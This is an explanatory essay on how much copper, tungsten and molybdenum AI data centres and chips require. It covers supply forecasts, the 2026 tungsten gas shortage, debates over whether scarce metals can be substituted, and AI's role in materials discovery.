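S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) estimates that a data centre built for AI training contains 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity. The figure for China is 47, because operators there install more duplicate power equipment. The study's funders include copper producers such as BHP and Rio Tinto, which gain if people expect copper to be scarce, but also Google, which buys the metal. JP Morgan estimates 20 to 40 tonnes per megawatt, according to The Northern Miner's *JP Morgan sees $5.50 copper, deficit worsening*, and an analyst quoted by Industrial Info Resources estimates up to 50. S&P Global's figure is towards the high end partly because it includes backup equipment, which some other estimates leave out. Across these estimates, a one-gigawatt data centre needs between 20,000 and 50,000 tonnes.

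The table shows how little of this copper is in the chips. An A100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about a kilowatt, so a megawatt runs roughly a thousand. The chip-wiring row assumes that all the wiring in one processor adds up to a solid copper sheet 3 micrometres thick.

| Copper's job | Copper per megawatt |
|---|---|
| Wires inside the processors | 20 g |
| Busbars in 54-volt racks | 0.2 t |
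| Accelerators, mostly heatsinks | 1.4 t |
| Whole data centre, including the rows above | 39 t |
| Power plants and grid serving it | about 28 t |

The last row divides the million tonnes of copper that S&P Global expects the power system to need for data centres in 2040 by the 36 gigawatts of capacity it expects companies to add that year. Other analysts put the share used outside the data centre itself higher. Benzinga's *The Meta-Scale Multiplier* cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that grid upgrades, power lines and on-site generation raise the combined demand for copper and aluminium to three or four times that of the data centre alone.

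### The half-million-ton mistake

A May 2025 post on Nvidia's developer blog gave a much larger number, saying that the rack busbars alone in a one-gigawatt data centre could require up to half a million tons of copper. AIwire (2025) reproduced the text, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to boost AI server racks to megawatt scale* repeated the figure and compared it with nearly half of US copper output.

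The original passage also stated that a one-megawatt rack at 54 volts needs up to 200 kilograms of busbar. A gigawatt is a thousand such racks, so the busbars would weigh 200 tonnes, which is 2,500 times less than half a million tonnes. A reader on Nvidia's forum made this calculation, and another suggested that the writer had meant pounds. That is probably right, since half a million pounds is 227 tonnes. Hackaday's *Size (and Units) Really Do Matter* also said the number was almost certainly a typo. Nvidia's post now gives 200,000 kilograms, although the update note at the end mentions only new partners and branding.

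The 200-kilogram figure is physically plausible. Delivering a megawatt at 54 volts requires a current of about 18,500 amperes. If each square millimetre of copper carries two amperes, a common design value, the busbar needs a cross-section of about 9,300 square millimetres. Two bars of that size, each two metres long, would weigh 330 kilograms, or about half that if they taper as the current branches off to the servers.

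Half a million tons of copper would be about 13 times S&P Global's estimate for the whole data centre. According to Wood Mackenzie, companies add 15 to 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity a year. At that rate, the busbars alone would take around 40 per cent of the world's mined copper if the half-million-ton figure were right. With the correct figure, they make up half a per cent of the copper in a data centre.

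### Data centres' share of world demand

Forecasts of how much copper data centres use differ by a factor of two or three. Most of the figures below come from press reports of bank research. SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026) gives Morgan Stanley's estimate, and *GCC Copper Demand Set to Surge on AI and Power Infrastructure Boom* (2026) gives UBS's. Pitts, a mining writer, gives JP Morgan's figure for 2026. The IEA's number is from its 2025 report on energy and AI, as quoted in The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*.

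| Forecaster | Recent demand (million tonnes) | Demand in 2030 (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | not given | 0.51 |
| JP Morgan | 0.48 in 2026 | nearly 1 |
| Morgan Stanley | 0.74 in 2026 | not given |
| UBS | about 1.0 in 2026, implied by its growth rate | 1.55 |
| S&P Global | 1.1 in 2025 | 1.8 |

The world uses about 28 million tonnes of refined copper a year, so these estimates put data centres at between 1.7 and 4 per cent of demand. Much of the difference is probably due to what each estimate counts. S&P Global's total for 2040 is 2.5 million tonnes, far more than 36 gigawatts of new data centres would need at 39 tonnes per megawatt. It seems to include the million tonnes for the power system. For the buildings alone, 2 to 3 per cent is a reasonable estimate for 2026.

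AI could also raise copper demand through robots. S&P Global estimates that a humanoid robot contains 4 to 8 kilograms of copper. If a billion were in use by 2040, making robots would take about 1.6 million tonnes of copper that year, as much as UBS expects all data centres to use in 2030.

Copper's price does little to restrain data-centre builders. In S&P Global's example, a 230-megawatt training centre costing $3 billion contains $115 million of copper, about 4 per cent of its cost. Wood Mackenzie puts the share below half a per cent, and counting the chips as part of the project would explain some of that gap. At either share, AI companies could pay double for copper and still build. Makers of cables and transformers would be affected by a price rise sooner, because copper accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of their products' prices, according to the IEA.

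### Supply to 2035

The IEA expects copper demand to grow by about 7 million tonnes by 2040. It projects that existing and announced projects will fall 25 per cent short of the mine supply the world will need in 2035. A year earlier, it projected a 30 per cent shortfall. New projects in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia account for much of the improvement.

The outlook for copper supply over the next few years looks worse than it did. *Acid test* (2026), a Mining.com article on the IEA's copper findings, reports that accidents and other disruptions cut mine output by 1.5 million tonnes in 2025, which is more than data centres used by any estimate in the table. More than 15 per cent of newly mined copper comes from plants that dissolve ore in sulphuric acid, which has been in short supply since the Strait of Hormuz closed.

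Buyers can't use more copper than exists, so the gap that forecasters often call a coming shortage would in practice raise the price until some buyers drop out and some miners expand. Prices went above $14,000 a tonne in May 2026, then fell to a seven-month low of about $12,500 on 18 November as AI shares dropped (MarketWatch's *Copper's plunge could make the AI data-center buildout more painful* (2026) gives the price per pound). *Red metal surplus masks a fight for supply* (Lazenby, 2026) reports that the market was in surplus by early December. None of this refutes a forecast for 2035, but it suggests treating the 25 per cent as a measure of how much has to change. The same caution applies to the 20-million-tonne shortfall that BloombergNEF projects for 2050, as reported in EconoTimes' *Copper Demand Could Exceed Supply by 20 Million Metric Tons in 2050*.

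Miners are slow to add supply because a new copper mine takes 17 years on average to go from discovery to first production, according to S&P Global. Exploration, studies and legal disputes take 12.2 of those years, the decision to build takes 2.6, and construction takes 2.3. Hardly any deposits found today will be producing by 2035, but one that has already cleared its studies and permits could be. Expanding an existing mine is usually faster, and expansions make up nearly half of the new supply that S&P Global sees in the pipeline.

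Ore is also getting poorer. The IEA reports that average grades have fallen by 40 per cent since 1991. In South America they fell from 1.3 per cent copper in 2000 to 0.7 per cent, so a mine there must process about 143 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, up from 77. Grades have fallen partly because miners take the richest ore first, leaving poorer ore, and partly because better machinery has made poor ore worth mining. S&P Global reports that the industry has added 400 million tonnes to its reserves and resources since 2005.

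A data centre uses 67 tonnes of copper per megawatt, including the power system. All the copper mined in a year, 23 million tonnes, would be enough for about 340 gigawatts of data centres, around 20 times what AI companies now build in a year. The 980 million tonnes in reserves would be enough for about 15 terawatts, four times the world's average electricity consumption.

### Skinner's barrier

Most of the crust's copper is outside any ore deposit. The geologist Brian Skinner argued in *A Second Iron Age Ahead?* (1976) that miners could not reach it simply by accepting ever lower grades. Copper in ore forms its own minerals, mostly sulphides, whereas in ordinary rock single copper atoms replace other metal atoms inside silicate minerals. Skinner called the boundary between the two the mineralogical barrier and placed it at roughly 0.1 per cent copper. He thought that no more than about 0.01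 per cent of the crust's copper was in rock above that grade.

The barrier matters because mills save energy by grinding ore just finely enough to free the sulphide grains, then floating the grains off in a froth. The concentrate is about a quarter copper, so the smelter melts only about four tonnes of material per tonne of metal. If the copper atoms are scattered through silicates, there are no grains to float off, so a refiner has to break down the whole rock.

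Grinding takes about 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, while melting takes around 470. At 0.1 per cent copper, a tonne of the metal requires at least 1,000 tonnes of rock. Grinding that much takes 20,000 kilowatt-hours and melting it takes 470,000, so by this rough calculation energy use rises more than twentyfold at the barrier, even though the grade has barely changed. In average crust, at 60 parts per million, melting alone takes 7.8 million kilowatt-hours per tonne of copper. At that rate, producing the 39 tonnes in a megawatt of data centre would take as much energy as the data centre uses in 35 years. Grinding today's South American ore for the same copper takes about as much as it uses in five days. Dissolving the rock in acid might take less energy than melting it, but it would use enormous amounts of acid.

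One objection is that nobody has shown where the barrier is, or that it is sharp. Skinner's argument assumes that the crust contains a large group of very poor rocks and a small group of rich ones, with little in between. Geologists have few measurements of intermediate rocks because miners have no reason to analyse them. Much of the copper in some basalts is in tiny sulphide grains, which a mill could in principle collect. The Aitik mine in Sweden already mines ore with about 0.2 per cent copper, so the industry is closer to Skinner's figure than its average grade suggests, and further experience may settle the question.

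Another objection is that the barrier exists but is far in the future. Stephen Kesler and Bruce Wilkinson (2008) modelled how copper deposits form, move through the crust and erode. They estimated that deposits within about 3.3 kilometres of the surface contain some 89 billion tonnes, nearly 4,000 years of mining at the 2025 rate. This is consistent with Skinner, since 0.01 per cent of the crust's copper is about 150 billion tonnes. Not counting copper for the grid, 89 billion tonnes would be enough to build data centres drawing about 2,300 terawatts. Their waste heat would come to 4.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, slightly more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Heat would therefore probably become a problem on Earth before the barrier did.

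Skinner didn't expect people to use the energy needed to cross the barrier. The "second iron age" of the title is a return to metals common in ordinary rock, such as iron and aluminium.

### Aluminium and higher voltage

An aluminium conductor must be thicker than a copper one to have the same resistance. A conductor's resistance equals its material's resistivity times its length, divided by its cross-sectional area. Aluminium has about 60 per cent of copper's conductivity, so its cross-section must be 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as large, which makes a round wire 29 per cent wider. But aluminium is less than a third as dense as copper, so the thicker conductor weighs half as much (1.67 × 2.70 ÷ 8.96 = 0.50).

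Half a tonne of aluminium can therefore replace a tonne of copper. S&P Global notes that manufacturers long regarded switching as likely once copper's price reached 3.5 to 4 times that of aluminium. At that ratio, the metal in an aluminium conductor costs only a seventh or an eighth as much. Smelting aluminium takes about 15,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. If aluminium could replace all 39 tonnes of copper in a megawatt of data centre, smelting it would take about as much electricity as that megawatt uses in 12 days. A builder facing Skinner's barrier would therefore choose aluminium.

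Utilities already use aluminium for most overhead lines, where weight matters and there is room for thicker cable. They prefer copper in substations and underground, where a thicker cable needs a larger trench or duct. S&P Global describes copper as "non-negotiable" inside dense AI clusters, because aluminium conducts heat less well and its thicker cables block airflow.

That seems too strong for busbars. The 200 kilograms of copper in a one-megawatt rack occupy about 22 litres, and aluminium replacements would occupy 37 litres of the rack's roughly 1,600. The joints are a harder problem, because aluminium forms an insulating oxide layer and slowly deforms under pressure, so bolted connections can loosen and overheat. Plating and spring washers deal with this at some cost.

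Cold plates could also use aluminium. If a chip gives off 100 watts per square centimetre through a plate 2 millimetres thick, the temperature drop across the plate is 5°C in copper and about 8°C in aluminium. Many systems can tolerate the extra 3°C, though aluminium corrodes quickly if the coolant also touches copper. Benzinga reports that cooling already accounts for about 55 per cent of the aluminium used inside data centres.

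Raising the voltage saves copper without substituting another metal. Current equals power divided by voltage, so a one-megawatt rack that draws 18,500 amperes at 54 volts draws only 1,250 at 800. If each square millimetre carries the same current, the busbar shrinks from 200 kilograms to about 14. SemiAnalysis' *Inside the 800VDC Revolution* gives a similar drop for a 600-kilowatt rack, from about 12,500 amperes to 750.

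Nvidia plans to start full production of 800-volt systems in 2027. The busbar saving is small beside 39 tonnes, but the change also affects the wiring between the power room and the racks, which now usually carries alternating current at 415 volts. That wiring needs three conductors and delivers about 240 watts per ampere in each, while direct current at 800 volts needs two and delivers 400, or 67 per cent more. Alternating current also loses some capacity because part of the current delivers no net power and because it crowds near the conductor's surface. In total, Nvidia says, the change allows 85 per cent more power through conductors of the same size, or the same power with 45 per cent less copper. More than 80 manufacturers are building products to its specification, according to Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*.

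### The narrowest wires

Chipmakers have a different reason to replace copper. An electron in pure copper travels about 40 nanometres on average before it scatters. In a wire narrower than that, it keeps hitting the sides and the boundaries between crystals, so resistance rises much faster than the smaller cross-section alone would explain. Copper atoms also leak into the surrounding insulator unless a barrier layer stops them, and the barrier takes up space without carrying much current.

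Ruthenium and molybdenum conduct worse than copper in bulk, but their electrons travel only about 7 and 11 nanometres between collisions, so their resistivity rises less in narrow wires. They also need little or no barrier. The table gives the effective resistivity of the whole trench in microohm-centimetres, calculated from textbook properties and a simple scattering formula, assuming a 2-nanometre barrier on each side of the copper. Real values depend on the quality of the surfaces and crystals.

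| Trench width | Copper and barrier | Ruthenium | Molybdenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 1.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| 40 nm | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 20 nm | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 nm | 31 | 16 | 14 |

Copper is the best choice at 40 nanometres and clearly the worst at 10. Only a chip's lowest few wiring layers are that fine, so copper would remain in the layers above.

The switch saves almost no copper, and with ruthenium it could create a new shortage. Miners recover only about 30 tonnes of ruthenium a year, as a by-product of platinum. If three layers of narrow wires used as much ruthenium as a solid film 45 nanometres thick, each wafer would contain about 40 milligrams. If 90 per cent of the ruthenium were wasted and each wafer held 30 large processors, each processor would take about 13 milligrams, so a year's ruthenium would be enough for around 2.3 billion processors. A year's tin could make 14 billion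 A100s. Molybdenum avoids the shortage, because mines produce roughly 260,000 tonnes a year.

### Why copper can still lack a good substitute

Graedel and colleagues at Yale found that copper has no good substitute across its main uses. They asked whether another material could take over each major use and perform about as well. Aluminium is an inferior replacement in most of copper's electrical uses because it conducts less well, takes up more room and makes worse joints. But a builder who has run short of copper only needs a replacement that is good enough, and a thicker aluminium busbar, at half the weight of the copper one, usually is. The Yale study would not count raising the voltage as substitution, since no material replaces the copper.

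The AI industry could also keep using copper where aluminium works badly if other users switched. S&P Global sees the most room for substitution in air conditioners, transformers, vehicles and buildings. If those users cut their copper use by an amount equal to a tenth of world consumption, they would free 2.8 million tonnes a year. That is enough for about 70 gigawatts of data centres, several times what companies now build annually.

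If aluminium replaced four-fifths of the copper inside a data centre, each megawatt would still need about 8 tonnes of copper, plus 16 tonnes of aluminium. The same copper supply would then be enough for five times as many data centres, not counting copper for the grid. Building 20 gigawatts a year would take about 310,000 tonnes of aluminium, less than half a per cent of what the world's smelters produce.

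## Tungsten and the evidence on substitution

Tiny tungsten plugs connect a chip's transistors to the lowest of its copper wires. Flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, also uses tungsten for the lines that select its cells. The price of tungsten rose sixfold in a rally that lasted into early 2026, according to the IEA. The agency ranks tungsten among the metals most exposed to supply problems, partly because it is hard to replace. Some memory makers were already replacing it, though, and their experience bears on a dispute that has run since the 1970s over whether industry can find a substitute for any element that runs short.

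### Tungsten from a gas

Chipmakers deposit tungsten from a gas because the metal has to fill holes only tens of nanometres wide. Each molecule of the gas, tungsten hexafluoride, has one tungsten atom and six fluorine atoms. At the hot surface of the wafer it reacts with hydrogen, which carries off the fluorine and leaves solid metal behind:

WF₆ + 3 H₂ → W + 6 HF

Flash memory manufacturers need especially large amounts of the gas because they stack the cells in hundreds of layers, a design called 3D NAND. Each layer has a word line, a thin sheet of metal that switches the cells at that height. To make the word lines, the manufacturer stacks alternating layers of two insulators, cuts slits through the stack, dissolves one of the insulators and uses the gas to fill the gaps with tungsten. On one wafer, 300 word lines, each 20 nanometres thick, contain up to 8 grams of tungsten, almost 7,000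 times the mass of hafnium in one flat gate film.

TrendForce's *Key Semiconductor Gas WF₆ Prices Reportedly Surge Over 200% as Supply Tightens* (2026) puts world output of tungsten hexafluoride (WF₆) at 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year. Tungsten makes up 62 per cent of the gas by mass, so producing it uses about 5,000 to 5,500 tonnes of the metal, or 6 to 7 per cent of the roughly 80,000 tonnes that mines produce each year.

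Much of this tungsten doesn't end up in chips. Factories process perhaps 20 million flash wafers a year, which would hold 160 tonnes of tungsten at 8 grams per wafer. The plugs and lines in other chips probably add no more than a few hundred tonnes. The rest passes through the machines unreacted or comes off when the factory etches and polishes the wafer. Scrubbers on the exhaust turn the unreacted gas into tungsten compounds that a refiner can recycle, so better recovery could replace a good deal of newly mined tungsten.

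### The shortage of 2026

High-purity tungsten powder accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of the cost of producing tungsten hexafluoride gas. Two Japanese companies, Kanto Denka and Central Glass, supply about a quarter of the world's gas and buy almost all their raw material from China, according to Huxiu's *中国钨粉出口管制引发日本六氟化钨产业震荡* (2026), a Chinese commentary. China already required export licences for tungsten. In January 2026 it also banned dual-use exports to Japan's military and to any buyer that might strengthen it. Recorded Chinese exports of high-purity tungsten powder to Japan were zero from February to April.

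Ma (2026), in *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?*, reports that Japan's imports from China of tungsten in all forms fell less, to half their 2025 monthly average in April.

Gas of 99.9999 per cent purity, the grade that advanced chips need, cost 2.2 to 3.0 million yuan a tonne in June, nearly three times the price in early April. In Chinese customs data, the average price of the gas was about $150 per kilogram in April, only 28 per cent more than in April 2025. The March price must therefore have been unusually low, and the widely quoted tripling between March and April overstates the rise.

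The Elec, a Korean trade publication, reported in April that both Japanese companies had warned Korean chipmakers of possible disruption. By June other outlets were reporting the warning as a permanent shutdown starting in July. Huxiu traced how successive retellings exaggerated it. At a results briefing on 8 June, Kanto Denka said it could still buy raw material, could use recycled tungsten and products from other countries, and would not have to stop. Kanto Denka Kogyo's earlier slides, *2026年３月期 決算説明会* (2026), report higher sales of specialty gases in the year to March, despite a fire at one plant, but most of that year came before the shortage.

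Reports of a July production halt at Central Glass remain unconfirmed. TSMC, one of its customers, expected no effect on its operations and said it had a range of suppliers, according to iFeng's *日本半导体大厂受中国制裁停产重要材料 台积电：没影响我们* (2026). Bazilian, Matisek and Owens (2026), in *China’s Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint*, also found in July that the gas was still available.

Chipmakers responded mainly by paying more and looking for other suppliers. The Korean gas makers SK Specialty and Foosung announced price rises of 70 to 90 per cent, which Samsung could afford. By Huxiu's figures, Samsung needs 920 to 1,000 tonnes of the gas in 2026. That would cost about $300 million to $440 million at June prices, well under one per cent of its chip sales. Finding a new supplier is harder, because building a gas plant and getting chipmakers to approve its product typically takes 18 to 24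 months.

Chinese gas makers gained the most. They have nearly half of world capacity, and some already sell to TSMC and Samsung. The largest, Peric, can make 2,000 tonnes a year and plans to add 1,000 in 2027. Controls on the powder therefore tend to move the next step of production to China as well. The shortage had not ended by September, when Liu (2026), in *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands*, reported that memory makers in South Korea, the United States and China were still driving up demand.

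### Why memory makers chose molybdenum

TechSpot reports that SK Hynix has verified a 375-layer flash chip and planned to mass-produce it by the end of 2026. Borecraft's *SK Hynix’s 375-layer NAND brings molybdenum to its word lines* describes molybdenum replacing tungsten in only some of the word lines. Wccftech's *SK Hynix Races Samsung to 400+ Layer NAND, but Must Abandon Tungsten* has a stronger headline, but the article links the replacement of tungsten to the 480- and 604-layer chips that SK Hynix plans to make later.

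Electrical resistance, not the shortage, prompted this change. As manufacturers add layers to flash memory, they also make each one thinner, and resistance rises in thin word lines for the same reason as in narrow copper wires. Samsung began using molybdenum in flash memory in 2024, before China put tungsten under export licensing, and a chip that enters production in late 2026 would have been in development well before tungsten prices soared.

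Tungsten's second disadvantage is that it needs a barrier between it and the surrounding insulator, usually made of titanium nitride, which conducts poorly. Without the barrier, fluorine from the gas used to deposit tungsten would attack the insulator. Manufacturers deposit molybdenum from compounds that contain chlorine instead of fluorine, and it needs little or no barrier. The table shows the effective resistivity of a line in microohm-centimetres, calculated in the same way as for the copper wires.

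| Line thickness | Tungsten with barrier | Tungsten without barrier | Molybdenum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 nm | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 nm | 43 | 18 | 14 |

Thick pieces of tungsten and molybdenum conduct almost equally well. At 20 nanometres, molybdenum is clearly better, mostly because it doesn't need the barrier layer that tungsten needs. Air Liquide's *Molybdenum* also attributes the switch to molybdenum to shrinking dimensions, although the company sells materials to chipmakers and has an interest in promoting new ones.

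So far molybdenum has replaced only a little tungsten. Huxiu estimates that flash makers will use about 30 tonnes of molybdenum in this step in 2027, which is less than 0.4 per cent of its figure of 8,000 to 11,000 tonnes for tungsten hexafluoride. But that percentage compares the weight of a metal with the weight of a gas. Tungsten is nearly twice as dense as molybdenum, so 30 tonnes of molybdenum fill the same space as 56 tonnes of tungsten, the amount in 91 tonnes of the gas. On that basis, the share is about 1 per cent. If the 30 tonnes count only the metal left in finished chips, and factories lose 90 per cent of their tungsten, the share is closer to 10 per cent. Molybdenum cannot yet replace tungsten in high-bandwidth memory or advanced processors, according to Huxiu, and AI accelerators depend on both.

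### Another metal from partly the same country

China mines about 80 per cent of the world's tungsten and about 40 per cent of its molybdenum. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China's export restrictions of February 2025 covered some molybdenum products as well as tungsten. A chipmaker that switches from tungsten to molybdenum may therefore still need an export licence if it buys from China, but it has more suppliers to choose from. Chile, Peru and the United States all mine molybdenum, largely as a by-product of copper. Europe has no mine producing molybdenite, the main ore, though a planned mine in Greenland could meet 30 per cent of European demand.

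Enough molybdenum is mined for it to replace tungsten in chips. If it replaced all the tungsten in the world's tungsten hexafluoride, with the same losses, chipmakers would need about 3,000 tonnes of molybdenum a year, a little over 1 per cent of mine output. They would still need plants to make the high-purity molybdenum compounds, and the plants could become the next bottleneck.

China dominates the tungsten market but has only about half the world's reserves, so a high price gives miners elsewhere a reason to reopen old mines or develop new ones.

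### Goeller and Weinberg's thirty elements

H. E. Goeller of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Alvin Weinberg, its former director, thought that an industrial society could eventually manage almost entirely without scarce metals. They presented the argument in *Age of substitutability* (1975), a lecture in Eindhoven, and published it in *Science* the following year. They reasoned that people need properties such as strength, transparency or conductivity, and seldom need a particular element to provide them. About 30 elements are so plentiful in rock, seawater and air that industry could hardly exhaust them. If these can do nearly every job adequately, the others may become expensive without causing much hardship.

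Goeller and Weinberg expected society to eventually depend on glass, plastic, wood, cement, iron, aluminium and magnesium, with relatively little loss of living standard. They made three exceptions: phosphorus, several other elements that crops need in small amounts, and fossil fuels, which industry burned for energy and could not recycle. Extracting materials from common rock and seawater takes more energy than extracting them from good ores, so the argument depends on plentiful energy, for instance from breeder reactors, fusion or sunlight.

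Mercury was their main example, because it seemed both scarce and hard to replace. They went through its uses and found another material or method for most of them. The physicist Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, objected that one metal proves little about the rest. He also considered mercury irreplaceable in some uses, because it is liquid at room temperature and dissolves gold and silver. The example has still held up fairly well, since manufacturers have removed mercury from most batteries, thermometers and chlorine plants. They did so mainly because it is poisonous, so this shows that substitutes were available but is weaker evidence about whether a shortage alone would have brought them into use.

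The argument's standard for an adequate substitute is also low for computing. People could live comfortably in a society with much slower processors, but an AI company would not regard slower ones as a substitute. A modern chip uses more than 60 elements, twice as many as are on Goeller and Weinberg's list. But two of their three exceptions concern farming, which matters little to an industry of machines.

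### Scoring the substitutes for 62 metals

Graedel and colleagues assessed possible substitutes for 62 metals and metalloids. They identified each element's main uses in 2008, covering at least 80 per cent of its use by mass. For each use, they searched the literature and asked materials scientists and product designers for the best replacement, however poor. They then rated its performance as exemplary, good, adequate or poor.

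The researchers divided a scale from 0 to 100 into quarters, one for each rating, and gave each rating the middle value of its quarter: 12.5 for exemplary, 37.5 for good, 62.5 for adequate and 87.5 for poor. A low score means the metal is easy to replace. The table shows their assessment of tungsten.

| Use | Share of tungsten | Best substitute | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemented carbides for cutting and mining tools | 50% | boron nitride | adequate | 62.5 |
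| Filaments, electrodes and welding | 15% | molybdenum | good | 37.5 |
| Tool steels and dies | 8.5% | molybdenum | good | 37.5 |
| Superalloys for turbines | 8.5% | nickel and molybdenum alloys | good | 37.5 |
| Other, such as pigments and counterweights | 18% | various | not rated | none |

Weighted by share, the four rated uses average about 53. The total could be from about 46 to 59, depending on the rating assumed for the other 18 per cent. Overall, tungsten is therefore neither easy nor especially hard to replace.

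Chips have no row in the table, so we can infer almost nothing about them from that average. But substitution in the uses the table does list affects chipmakers' supply. If toolmakers still use half of all tungsten, cutting their use by an eighth would free about 5,000 tonnes a year, roughly as much as all the world's tungsten hexafluoride contains. They might do this by using boron nitride or recycling more worn tools. A refiner would still have to purify the metal for chipmaking.

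For about a dozen of the 62 metals, the substitutes in their main uses were inadequate or apparently didn't exist. The widely used metals chromium, manganese and lead, like copper, had no good substitutes. Rhenium, rhodium, yttrium, thallium, strontium and several rare earths were also hard to replace. None of the 62 had exemplary substitutes in every major use, and Graedel and colleagues concluded that substitution is not a general solution to scarcity. They argued that substitution has become largely independent of price, because often no suitable material exists at any price.

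The finding that no metal has perfect substitutes is not very surprising. If another material had done some job equally well at lower cost, manufacturers would probably have switched to it already, and the job would no longer be one of the metal's uses. A survey of existing uses therefore mostly covers those where the metal is better or cheaper than the alternatives. The dozen metals with inadequate substitutes are stronger evidence, because replacing them would seriously reduce performance.

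Even those ratings can go out of date. In 2008, europium, one of the dozen or so, was used mainly in the phosphors of fluorescent lamps and screens. LED lighting, which needs far less europium for the same light, has since replaced most of the fluorescent lamps, so nobody had to find an element that behaves like europium.

### Ayres's limits

Ayres rejected the idea that substitution is unlimited, but also the idea that the economy must run down as it uses up its best ores. With enough energy, he argued, people can recycle scarce metals indefinitely. But he thought that most engineering problems have a best solution, and that in many fields engineers have already found it or come close. For example, glass has long been the best material for windows, and he saw no metal besides copper and aluminium for ordinary electrical wiring.

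He combined this with Skinner's mineralogical barrier, the jump in the energy needed to extract a metal once its true ores run out. By his figures, extracting a tonne of lead from ordinary rock would take 400,000 gigajoules, 40,000 times as much as extracting it from present ores. If the best material became that expensive, users would have to switch to a worse one.

Much of Ayres's case concerns human survival. He asked whether people could make a barren planet habitable within 200 years using only sunlight, water and average rock, and answered no because they would need oxygen, food and phosphorus. Machines need much less of each. He also wrote that new combinations of materials were still appearing in microelectronics, and that the final limits of artificial intelligence were not yet in sight.

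Some of his examples no longer hold up. He wrote that LEDs turn all their electricity into visible light and that the scarcity of metals such as indium was the main obstacle to mass-producing them. LEDs still lose much of their energy as heat, and scarcity did not stop them from dominating lighting, because each chip contains only a trace of indium. He also could not find an industrial process for turning carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons, though chemists have known since about 1900 how to make methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen.

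A fixed task can have a best material, but that material may no longer be best when a designer changes the product's size, voltage or layout, so a limit on one design need not apply to the next. Tungsten was a good choice for word lines, and copper for a chip's narrowest wires, until these became too thin.

### Redesign takes years and can move the problem

Graedel and colleagues acknowledge two successes against shortages, both of which came from developing new materials rather than replacing one metal with another in an existing material. In the 1970s, fighting in Zaire cut the supply of cobalt, which strong magnets then needed. Researchers at General Motors and elsewhere developed excellent cobalt-free magnets. (The paper mentions batteries here, but the replacement it describes is a magnet.) Later, when rhenium was short, General Electric developed turbine alloys with little or no rhenium.

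The cobalt case also shows how a solution can create a new dependence, because manufacturers who no longer relied on central Africa came to rely on China. The shortage became acute in 1978, and the new magnets, made of neodymium, iron and boron, appeared in 1983. Neodymium is a rare earth, and magnets that must work at high temperatures often also need dysprosium, one of the metals with the worst scores in the Yale ratings. When China restricted seven heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, in April 2025, some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production, according to the IEA.

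General Electric's alloys did better in this respect because they needed less of the scarce metal. Molybdenum word lines fall in between. Like many substitutes, molybdenum is chemically similar to the element it replaces, and it sits directly above tungsten in the periodic table. But the two metals come largely from different mines, and China's share of molybdenum is half its share of tungsten. Chemical similarity is therefore a reason to check the supplier, but it doesn't by itself mean that the supply risk is the same.

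Price probably drives substitution more effectively than Graedel and colleagues suggest, but it acts slowly. The cobalt and rhenium shortages both prompted successful research, though the results came too late to help in the first years. A 2012 European Parliament study quoted by Graedel and colleagues found that most substitutes were still in research and development. A buyer facing an embargo next month can use stocks, recycled metal or an older design, but has far fewer options than one planning ten years ahead.

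More recent research is also more encouraging about the options themselves. Teixeira, Gabbett and colleagues (2026), in *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials*, compared nanomaterials for electronics, batteries and solar cells. They found that high-performing materials made from heavily imported elements almost always had European-sourced alternatives with comparable performance. They measured Europe's self-reliance in each element with this formula:

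self-reliance = 100 × [1 − (I × (1 − R))^(1 − f)]

Here I is the share of supply that Europe imports, R is the share that recycling provides, and f is the largest supplier country's share of imports. If imports cover half of Europe's needs after recycling, the score is 32 when the largest supplier provides 44 per cent of those imports and 11 when it provides 83 per cent. A compound's score is the geometric mean of its elements' scores, weighted by the number of atoms. If one element scores zero, so does the compound, however plentiful the other elements are, much as a single missing element stops production in the recipe formula.

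The result is promising, but it relies on the best performance reported for laboratory samples, which may be hard to reproduce reliably on millions of wafers. The index can also make a supply chain look more secure than it is. Teixeira and colleagues point out that Europe rates as self-reliant in hafnium even though it imports all the zircon that hafnium comes from. A score for Europe is also a poor guide to supply worldwide. Europe imports 99 per cent of the magnesium it uses, although magnesium is one of the most abundant elements in the crust.

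### AI and the search for new materials

AI can speed up the search for candidate substitutes. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted about 380,000 new stable crystals, 736 of which other laboratories had independently made. "Stable" means that a crystal is calculated to be one that should not break down into other compounds. Stability doesn't show that a crystal can be made cheaply or that it could replace a scarce metal.

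Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, proposes crystals with properties that the user specifies. As a test, researchers requested a material with a resistance to compression of 200 gigapascals, then made one of the proposals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured resistance was 169 gigapascals, roughly what they had requested, but the compound did not replace anything scarce, and tantalum is itself fairly rare.

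A closer example is a rare-earth-free magnet that the British company Materials Nexus announced in 2024. The company said AI had cut the design work to about three months, and its partners made samples. Going from samples to factory production of thousands of tonnes of magnets with the same strength and heat resistance would still take much more work.

Chipmakers have already made word lines from molybdenum, a metal known long before AI. The hard part was finding a compound to deposit it from, building machines that could handle the compound and testing the finished chips. If approving a substitute for another chip material takes as long as approving a new source of tungsten hexafluoride, a year and a half or more of work would remain even after AI had correctly predicted which material to use. AI could shorten some of that work by choosing better experiments and running many at once. In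 a severe shortage, a chipmaker might also accept a less thoroughly tested material, because discarding some faulty chips could cost less than leaving a factory idle.

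## An AI-run industry that keeps doubling, without nanotechnology

An AI that directed mines, refineries, chip plants and robots could probably find and test substitutes faster than people do, but it would also use up materials much faster if it kept expanding. The industry it would start from was mainly short of factories, memory chips and electricity in 2026.

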